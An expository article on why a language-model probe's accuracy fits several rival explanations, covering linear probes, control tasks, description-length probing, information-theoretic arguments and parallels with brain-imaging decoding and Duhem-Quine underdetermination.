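# Underdetermination in probing: why one probe result fits several explanations of a language model

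## Probes, activations and underdetermination

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of a text, such as the tense of its main verb, from a language model's internal activity. Probing developed around 2015 and 2016, when several groups trained classifiers on word vectors and on the hidden states of translation systems, and it is now a standard way to study the internals of neural networks. Probes are useful because billions of raw numbers are too many to interpret by eye, while a classifier's accuracy is easy to measure.

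A probe's score can fit several explanations of the model. Suppose a probe picks out past-tense sentences 95% of the time. This result fits the hypothesis that the model represents tense, but it also fits others. The probe may have learned the distinction by itself, the words of the sentence may reveal the tense, or the information may be present in the model without affecting anything the model writes. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations.

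### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which a model might receive as "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model's basic task is to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how a language model turns text into a prediction. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is generic at this stage. A stack of layers then revises it. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with larger weights on the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention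 can add information about the class to the vector for "it". The vectors that leave the last layer determine the prediction.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a five-token sentence produces 160 activations. A probe usually receives one of them, or an average over the sentence.

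### Fitting a probe for tense

Take past versus present tense. The researcher collects sentences and gives each a label $z$: 1 for "The lawyer saved the author", 0 for "The lawyer saves the author". The model stays frozen, which means that its weights no longer change and that only the probe learns anything from here on. The researcher runs every sentence through the model, records the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits a logistic regression to the recorded vectors:

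$$P(\text{past}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, the product $w\cdot h$ multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results, and $b$ is a constant. If activations had only two numbers, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$, then a sentence with $h=(1.5,\,0.5)$ would get $w\cdot h+b=2$ and a probability of 0.88 of being past. A sentence with $h=(0.2,\,1.1)$ would get $-1.2$ and a probability of 0.23. Fitting the probe means searching for the $w$ and $b$ that make this sum small over the training sentences, where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "past" for sentence $i$:

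$$-\sum_i \big[z_i\log p_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Such a probe is linear. It cuts the space of activations with one flat boundary, past on one side and present on the other.

The last step is to test the probe on sentences that were not used to fit it. This is essential because a linear probe on Llama's activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers for a two-way choice. With fewer training sentences than that, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on those sentences is not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

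Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, applied this procedure to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. They labelled 1,543 sentences, summed each sentence's activations into one vector (scaled for length), and fitted a version of the formula that handles several classes, to include the future tense. On 281 test sentences from a different source, the best probe reached an F1 score of 1.0, the maximum on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score was already above 0.9 at the embedding layer, before attention moves information between words, so much of what the probe needs is in the individual tokens, and the later layers add the rest.

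A property is decodable when a probe predicts it from activations better than a stated baseline, so whether it counts as decodable depends on the baseline. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb from the output of sentence encoders, which predate today's language models. They used 100,000 training sentences and kept the main-verb forms in the test set out of the training set, so that the probe could not memorise verbs. With an encoder trained to translate English into German, the probe scored 90.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored almost as well with a plain average of the word vectors and no encoder (89.1%), and with an encoder that had random weights (89.2%). Conneau and colleagues attributed these high baseline scores to the test sentences. In 95.2% of them, the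 main verb had the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence, so a probe could do well without finding the main verb.

### One sentence, four targets

Researchers have trained probes for much more ambitious targets than tense, and the sentence "The lawyer saved the author" is enough to show how the main kinds differ.

Word meanings, or lexical concepts, belong to single words. In "The lawyer saved the author", "lawyer" means a person with a certain profession, and "saved" means rescued, not stored as a file. Syntax concerns how the words combine. "The lawyer" is the subject, and "saved" forms a phrase with its object, "the author". Semantic roles are the parts participants play in the event, whatever their grammatical position. The lawyer is the agent, who acts, and the author is the patient, who is affected. The proposition is the claim that the whole sentence expresses, that the lawyer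 saved the author. It can be true or false, and a differently worded sentence, or a French one, can express it too.

These four usually travel together, which is why a probe for one can succeed by reading another. Small changes to the sentence pull them apart:

| Changed sentence | Word meanings | Syntax | Semantic roles | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | same | subject and object trade places | swapped | different |
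| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | same | same |
| The lawyer rescued the author | one word replaced | same | same | nearly the same |
| The lawyer did not save the author | same, plus "not" | negated clause | same | the contradictory one |

The boundary between syntactic and semantic information is not firm. Conneau and colleagues classified tense as semantic, though they conceded that the line between their syntactic and semantic tasks was "somewhat arbitrary". Klerings and colleagues treat tense as grammar. A high score on a tense probe can therefore be taken as evidence of either semantic or grammatical ability.

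### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates underdetermination with a shopping bill. Someone spent ten dollars on apples and oranges, and apples cost one dollar each and oranges two. The total rules out six oranges but doesn't settle whether they bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination.

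The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a deeper version of the problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a book first published in 1906. One of his examples concerns polarised light. Franz Neumann held that its vibrations run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, light and dark bands should appear in a certain apparatus. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who uses the potential energy instead can keep Neumann's hypothesis and accept Wiener's result. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions like Wiener's. When a prediction fails, at least one of these must be wrong, but in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which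 one should be changed".

Sometimes the auxiliary assumption is at fault. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they named Vulcan, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong.

Probing studies have the same structure. "The model represents tense" predicts no score at all until someone adds that the labels are correct, that this type of probe can read the form in which the model stores tense, that the researcher has picked the right layer and token, and that the dataset offers no shortcut to the answer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, makes the dependence explicit by writing the score as

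$$\mathrm{Perf}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$$

where $g$ is the probe, $f$ the model, $\mathcal{D}_O$ the data that trained the model and $\mathcal{D}_P$ the data for the probe. A change in any of them can move the number.

Conneau and colleagues took their tense labels from an automatic parser. When one of them checked 200 test sentences by hand, only 85% of the labels were right. The probe on averaged word vectors matched the labels 89.1% of the time. If the sample was representative, the probe matched some of the parser's mistakes.

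The same work also gave reason to doubt the type of probe. One encoder had learned to reproduce its input sentence, which it could hardly do without keeping track of the words. Yet the probe could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the words were present but stored in a complex way that their probe could not easily read. Poincaré defended Neumann in the same way.

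A probe's accuracy can depend on which token's activation it reads. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) investigates where a Qwen3 model distinguishes short-term from long-term choices. Probing was first done at a line break that ends every prompt in the model's chat format, and accuracy was about 93%. At the last token of the choice itself, it was 99.2%. If the first figure had been 50%, a researcher who probed only the line break might have wrongly concluded that the model does not encode the distinction.

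Duhem confined the argument to physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951) extended it to all knowledge, including logic. He argued that we test our statements about the world against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", so a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others, even by claiming that a contrary observation was a hallucination. Quine did not recommend doing this. On his account, we prefer the revision that disturbs our other beliefs least.

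The problems described so far come from failed predictions, but most published probe results are successes. These raise a different problem, because evidence that confirms one theory may confirm a rival just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this contrastive underdetermination. Duhem also recognized it, arguing that refuting the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, because light might be a third thing nobody has imagined.

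Some of these ties are temporary, like the one about the apples, which a look into the shopping bag would settle. Others would remain after any observation. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no measurement could tell the two apart. Quine later held that physical theory in general is underdetermined in this second way, even by all possible observations.

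Many philosophers reject such a general claim. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, called it "little more than speculation". Larry Laudan objected that its defenders show only that rival theories are logically possible, when they need to show that it would be reasonable to believe them. Philip Kitcher asked to see an actual rival before giving up confidence in anything. These are good objections to a thesis about all of science, but they do little to settle what a probe score shows, because specific rival explanations already exist. One is that the probe counts the other verbs in the sentence, an explanation that comes with a figure of 95.2%.

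Whether a tie between explanations of a probe score is temporary depends on what evidence the researcher may use. A model can be split at layer $l$ into the part that computes the activations, $f_l$, and the part that turns them into a prediction, $u$, so that $f(x)=u(f_l(x))$. Two models could have the same $f_l$ but differ in $u$, so that only one of them uses the tense information in its activations. A probe at layer $l$ receives identical vectors from both models, so it must score the same on both, however many sentences are tested. If probe scores at that layer are the only permitted evidence, whether the model uses tense is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this evidence would settle the question. An intervention, an experiment that changes the activations during a run and measures the effect on the output, can break the tie because its result depends on $u$.

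Kyle Stanford argues that the serious threat comes from alternatives that nobody has thought of yet and that fit the present evidence equally well. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of such alternatives. Even good experiments leave this problem, because a researcher who has eliminated every known rival is still assuming that there are no others.

### The word in the pond

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use a pond to illustrate the difference between decoding and representing. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a person with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples. The word would then be decodable from the pond, but nobody would want to say that the pond represents it.

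Millière and Buckner take from mainstream philosophy an account of representation with three conditions. A state that represents something must carry information about it, the state must influence what the system does in a way that suits the task, and the system must be able to get the matter wrong. The pond's ripples meet only the first condition, which is also the only one an ordinary probe tests. For a language model, the other two have testable counterparts. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner propose checking whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations at that moment, and then shifting the activations towards "singular" to see whether the verb changes to match. If it does, the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

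The comparison between a pond and a language model is inexact, because nothing in the pond takes the ripples as input, whereas each layer of the model computes from the activations of the layer below. Tense information at layer 10 is therefore available to layer 11, but a probe at layer 10 cannot detect whether layer 11 uses it.

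## Six explanations that fit the same probe result

A probe score doesn't settle whether later layers use a piece of information, and it leaves other questions open too, as an invented example shows. A researcher gives a language model unfinished sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet" and trains a linear probe to tell from the activation at the last token whether the subject is singular or plural. Half the subjects are plural, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new sentences, the probe is right 92% of the time.

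The researcher's theory is that the model works out whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose between "is" and "are". This theory predicts a high score, but so do five other explanations, most of which attribute much less ability to the model.

### What each explanation requires of the model

The probe itself may have learned the property from its training labels. This requires only that the activations differ from noun to noun. The labels mark sentences about keys as plural and sentences about a lawyer as singular, and fitting the probe stores these pairings in its weights, much like a list of nouns with their labels. If the same nouns appear in the test sentences, these stored pairings give the right answers.

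The property may instead come from the input embeddings. The embedding of "keys" may differ from that of "key" in the same way that other plurals differ from their singulars, so a probe could recognise plural nouns missing from its training data. The layers in between would only have to preserve this difference, without identifying the subject. Layers with random weights can do that, as Conneau and colleagues' random encoder did for tense.

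In one sense the input is the source of every probe result. The model computes the activation $h$ from the sentence $x$, so $h$ cannot carry more information about the label $z$ than the sentence does:

$$I(z;h)\le I(z;x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that the same inequality applies to the brain. A sophisticated decoder can read an object's category from early visual areas, long before the stages that specialise in objects. Later stages cannot add information about the image, but they can make the information easier to use. Information about the subject's grammatical number is likewise present in any network that does not lose it on the way, so a claim that a model "computes" that number must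 be about the form of the information and its use.

A third possibility is that the probe relies on a proxy. In most sentences, the noun nearest the verb matches the subject in number, though in "The keys to the cabinet" the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. If the two match in 92% of the test sentences, a probe that detects only the number of the nearest noun scores 92%, even if the activations carry no information about which noun is the subject. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which ripe apples are red and unripe ones green, so a brain response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to include a variety of apple that can be green when ripe, which separates colour from ripeness.

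Pohl and colleagues also give a way to measure the difference. They define the sensitivity of a neural response to a feature as the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. For the probe this is $I(z;h)/H(z)$, where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation. If the probe's errors fall equally on singular and plural subjects, a score of 92% implies a sensitivity of at least 0.60. Conditional sensitivity asks the same question with the nearest noun $n$ held fixed:

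$$\frac{I(z;h\mid n)}{H(z\mid n)}$$

If the activation carries only the number of the nearest noun, this comes to 0.

Another possibility is that the activation carries the subject's number, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. The model would then have separated the subject from the other nouns, but it might choose "is" or "are" based on the nearest noun or familiar strings of words, and the probe would still score 92%.

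Information that the model uses within another structure is harder to recognise. Suppose the model has no separate variable for grammatical number and instead tracks which verb form it will need ("is", "are", "was" or "were"). A probe can recover number from this by grouping "are" with "were". The model does use the information, and changing it would change the verb, but the probe's labels hide the fact that the model combines number with tense. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates the general problem with a simulation that decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features, although the two systems encode numbers differently.

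Researchers studying how the brain represents the number of items in a collection have run into this difficulty. Pohl and colleagues recount that magnetic stimulation of parts of the human parietal cortex impairs people's processing of number, and that monkeys stop responding to number when drugs silence number-sensitive neurons in that region. So the brain uses something in the region to process number. But in some experiments the neural responses also depended on the size of the items, which suggests that the region may represent a mixture of numerical and spatial size.

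Finally, the model may use the property as the theory says. In that case, it represents the subject's number separately from tense, the nearest noun and the subject's identity, and later layers use this representation to select the verb form. This explanation must also account for the missing 8%. Some labels may be wrong, or the model may sometimes represent the subject's number incorrectly, in which case it should tend to produce the wrong verb form in the same sentences.

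Several of these explanations can be partly true at once. For instance, the embeddings might account for most of the 92% and real computation for the rest.

### How far a high score should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should shift belief between two explanations. Let $A$ be the theory, $B$ the nearest-noun proxy and $E$ the probe result:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

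The odds of $A$ over $B$ after the result equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the result is under $A$ than under $B$. If the result is equally probable under both, the odds don't change, even if the probe scores highly.

As an invented example, suppose a score this high has probability 0.90 under the theory and 0.85 under the proxy explanation. The ratio is 1.06, so someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would now favour the theory by 51% to 49%.

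The researcher then runs a control, testing the probe only on sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. Suppose a good score has probability 0.80 under the theory and 0.10 under the proxy. A good score multiplies the theory's odds by 8, and the same person now gives the theory 89%. A poor score, with probability 0.20 under the theory and 0.90 under the proxy, would have divided the odds by 4.5.

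The original score is no more informative when all six explanations are considered. If each starts with a probability of one in six, and the score has probability 0.90 under the theory and 0.85 under each of the others, the theory's probability rises from 16.7% to 17.5%. Collecting more results of the same kind doesn't help much. Matching the single control would take 37 independent results, and probe results are rarely independent, since a shortcut in one set of sentences is likely to recur in the next.

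In practice, researchers would have to judge these probabilities for themselves, and the calculation would leave out any seventh explanation they hadn't thought of. But if the activations carried no information about grammatical number, a probe would almost never get 920 out of 1,000 test sentences right. A score this high is therefore strong evidence that the activations contain something related to the label, though only weak evidence about what that something is or does.

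### Properties that a model did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether information can be "present but unused" in a model. This may seem the least likely of the six explanations, since useless information would not appear to help a model in training. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence makes a second sentence true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help a model choose an answer. They made similar datasets in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every object was singular (43,178 pairs).

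For comparison, they trained the same kinds of models on equally sized random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property did vary. They then froze all the models and probed them for the property on separate sentences. Like Conneau and colleagues, they made sure the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

The models were small and predate today's language models. One added up the word vectors. The others were BiLSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word in both directions, and they differed in how they condensed the result into one vector. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for two of the BiLSTMs; guessing would give 50%.

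| Property | How the BiLSTM forms its vector | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | average of all states | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Tense | last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Subject number | average of all states | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Subject number | last state | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Object number | average of all states | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Object number | last state | 72.7 | 72.8 |

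Making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points across all four models and three properties, and accuracy rose in two of the twelve comparisons.

Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging BiLSTM from random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number. The pretrained vectors therefore account for about two-thirds of the margin over guessing for tense and one-third for subject number. The rest of the margin did not depend on usefulness either. With random starting vectors, the probe for tense scored 63.1% on the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 63.8% on its counterpart.

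In this part of the experiment, the "past-tense" data probably still included some present-tense sentences, because the sorting procedure, which used an automatic parser, agreed with the existing tense labels only 89.4% of the time. Other verbs in the sentences could also vary.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a model on artificial strings of the letters a and b to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could tell whether a string contained one considerably more often than chance. When they made the model smaller, it did the task about equally well but the probe's accuracy fell, which suggests that useless information persists when the model has spare capacity.

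These experiments show that information can be decodable without being needed for the task. They do not show how often information goes unused in a current language model, which has far more room in its activations but also far more to store. The design would also be hard to repeat on such a model, because its task is to predict the next token in almost any text, and tense and number are useful for that in some texts. It is more practical to ask whether the model uses them for a particular output, which requires an intervention to answer.

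The problem has reappeared in newer models that reason partly in activations instead of written steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of current methods for explaining neural networks, cites recent findings that these hidden "thoughts" often do not cause the models' answers, although researchers have proposed explanations of how the thoughts shape the answers.

### The same dispute in brain imaging

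Neuroscientists were arguing about this inference before it became a concern in language model research. In functional MRI, a scanner tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers train a linear classifier on the pattern across many voxels to tell, for example, which of two images a person is viewing. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe a principle behind much of this work, which they call the decoder's dictum, and argue that it is false. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

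If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read it. On many theories, a neuron reads a pattern by adding up its inputs with different weights, and a linear classifier does much the same. So if the classifier can extract the information, a neuron could too. Language-model researchers have made a similar argument for linear probes. Belinkov cites a warning from a 2018 study that a more complex probe might find features the network does not use.

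Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one of their examples, a classifier identified the direction of moving images with 86% accuracy from activity in the primary visual cortex, V1, but with only 65% accuracy from a region called V5 or MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ respond to direction, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Pohl and colleagues describe an intervention that confirms the importance of the lower-scoring region. Electrically stimulating neurons in monkeys' MT shifted the direction of motion that the animals reported.

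A low score can be just as misleading. In the anterior face patches of macaques, single-neuron recordings show that the cells strongly represent face identity, but a classifier using MRI data could not decode it.

One remedy is to require that the decoded information also predict behaviour. In one study, researchers could decode the category of a shape from two visual regions, but decoding worked better when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes in only one of those regions. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being in a form that the brain can read. They would also require a psychological model of how people use the pattern of brain activity. For instance, if people decide by comparing a stimulus with a boundary between categories, they should respond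 more slowly when the pattern it evokes lies closer to the classifier's boundary, and experiments have found that they do.

Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can’t Do*, distinguishes finding reliable signs of a mental process from finding the mechanism that produces it, two aims that decoding studies often confuse. A brain pattern can be a reliable sign of a process, as a biomarker is of a disease, without being part of that mechanism. Classifiers are good at finding such signs, but they don't track causes. Weiskopf mentions a study that decoded the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of all voxels, spread over almost every major part of the brain. It would be odd to conclude that processing rewards and punishments is the function of all these regions.

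The best reply to this criticism comes from Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*. Roskies agrees that successful classification does not reveal what information the classifier relied on, but defends a related method, similarity analysis. It measures how alike the brain's responses to different things are, and compares the resulting pattern of similarities with others. The patterns for animal pictures are closely alike in humans and monkeys, although the human data came from blood flow and the monkey data from single neurons. In another study, differences between people's patterns predicted differences in how similar those people judged familiar objects to be. A shortcut in one dataset is less likely to produce this kind of agreement. Roskies calls what the method finds "provisional representations".

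Roskies also argues that critics hold brain imaging to a higher standard than they hold psychology. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the objects were the same or mirror images. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects. Psychologists took this as evidence that people rotate a mental image, although reaction times don't show what in the brain does the rotating.

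This is a fair defence of treating indirect evidence as evidence, but it does not justify the dictum. Roskies concedes that similarity analysis can't show whether later brain processes use the information, and regards causal tests as a crucial further step. Such tests are difficult in people but, as Roskies notes, relatively easy in artificial networks, so researchers who study language models have less reason to settle for provisional representations.

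Similarly, in Pohl and colleagues' framework, decoding accuracy measures only sensitivity. A convincing case that a brain response represents a feature also includes evidence of specificity (the response changes mainly when the feature does), invariance (it stays the same when other things change) and functionality (the brain uses it). Few studies address all four, so strong evidence comes only from a combination of studies.

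Even then, researchers have to name the feature. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that scientists choose such labels for convenience. For example, a response to faces also correlates with two dots above a curved line, and "face" is the more helpful description for readers. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies that the differences the brain can detect and use narrow the choice. By that standard, whether "subject number" is the right label for what the probe found depends on which distinctions the model's later layers respond to, so the label's fit with the probe's output cannot settle it.

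## Controls that test the probe itself

A probe may score high even when the model contributes little, because the probe may have learned the property from its labels or picked it up from the input. Researchers check for this by running the same probe in a case where the model could not have contributed, and measuring how much the score drops.

### Arbitrary labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task, in which a probe has to learn meaningless labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where each word is labelled as a noun, a verb or another of 45 possible tags. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random. If "dog" gets "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences is labelled an adverb, whatever the context. Nothing in a language model's training would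 lead it to encode these random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that runs two recurrent layers over word embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorising words, so that score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

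Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. High selectivity makes word-by-word memorisation a poor explanation, but the regularity that the probe found may still come from the input. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. The network had learned nothing about context, yet the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. A proxy can also be just as regular as the target property. For example, a probe for the subject's number that relies on the nearest noun would also do much better on the real labels than on random ones. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

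Accuracy on the control task also depends on the activations, not just on the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second and 75.7% with the random network. If a probe can easily identify the word from the activations, it can also easily learn an arbitrary tag for that word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a new type of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. It ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, the opposite of what the other tests had found.

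Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words but are harder to define for whole sentences. Researchers still use them for words, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and have begun to adapt them to other targets. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will have the desired effect when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link to the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26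 for Qwen-2.5-7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This rules out position alone as the explanation for the probes' success, which a control with ordinary random labels would not have done.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even when one needs much more training or is much more complex. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number by treating probing as data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 0.15 bits when $p=0.9$ and 0.74 bits when $p=0.6$. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the total must also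 include the bits needed to convey it.

One method, the online code, conveys the probe indirectly. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost over $S$ blocks is

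$$L=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in\text{block }i}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(z_j\mid h_j)$$

where $z_j$ is a label, $h_j$ is its activation, and $p_{i-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i-1$ blocks. As an invented example, take 1,000 labels for past or present tense, with a first block of 100 that costs 100 bits, and let Alice and Bob train only once. If those 100 labels are enough for the probe to give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the other 900 cost 137 bits and the total is 237. If the probe manages only 0.6, the total is 763. A property that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore gets a short code.

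Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Code lengths in the table are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

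At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Their other method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units the probe doesn't need. On the language model's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

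Description length also separates trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights above them. For semantic roles, accuracy on the first layer was 91.9% with the trained network and 84.4% with the random one. The code lengths were 212 and 365 respectively, compared with 381 for the embeddings alone, so the random layer barely shortened the code. The measure can still fail, as it did for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for ELMo's second layer.

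A short code makes it unlikely that the probe's accuracy comes mostly from its own learning, but the regularity it uses can still come from the input. A probe on the random network's activations compressed the part-of-speech labels by a factor of 38.5, compared with 58.8 for the trained network. Description length is no better than selectivity at detecting a proxy, because a simple proxy also yields a short code.

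### Why a bigger probe might be better

Both of these methods penalise probes that can learn too much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this is a mistake. They started from the inequality given earlier, $I(z;h)\le I(z;x)$, which means that processing a sentence cannot add information about a label. They then assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certainly true when activations are long lists of numbers. In that case, an ideal decoder could reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so the inequality also holds in reverse:

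$$I(z;h)=I(z;x)$$

BERT, a language model from 2018, therefore contains exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. A network with random weights would too, provided it kept sentences distinct. Establishing this requires no experiment, and a high score from a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT.

The argument has a consequence for probe size. Nobody can compute $I(z;h)$ directly, but a probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

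$$I(z;h)\ge H(z)-H_q(z\mid h)$$

$H(z)$ is again the uncertainty about the label, and $H_q(z\mid h)$ is the probe's average loss per label, where the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a closer estimate. If the aim is to measure information, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between finding a property in the activations and learning to predict it from them.

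Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned weights. They also saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since people have to memorise much of a language.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed using the word itself as a baseline and measuring how much information the activation adds to it. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context, in eleven languages. For part-of-speech tags, BERT was more informative in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, it was more informative in all eleven, by at most 12.2%. Because a word alone mostly determines its part of speech, they concluded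 that tagging is a poor test of what a model encodes about syntax.

In Turkish, the estimate for tags put BERT 4.2% behind fastText. This is impossible in theory, because BERT's activation also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues explained that their probes had too little data to extract all the information, and conceded that their framework didn't measure how easy information is to extract.

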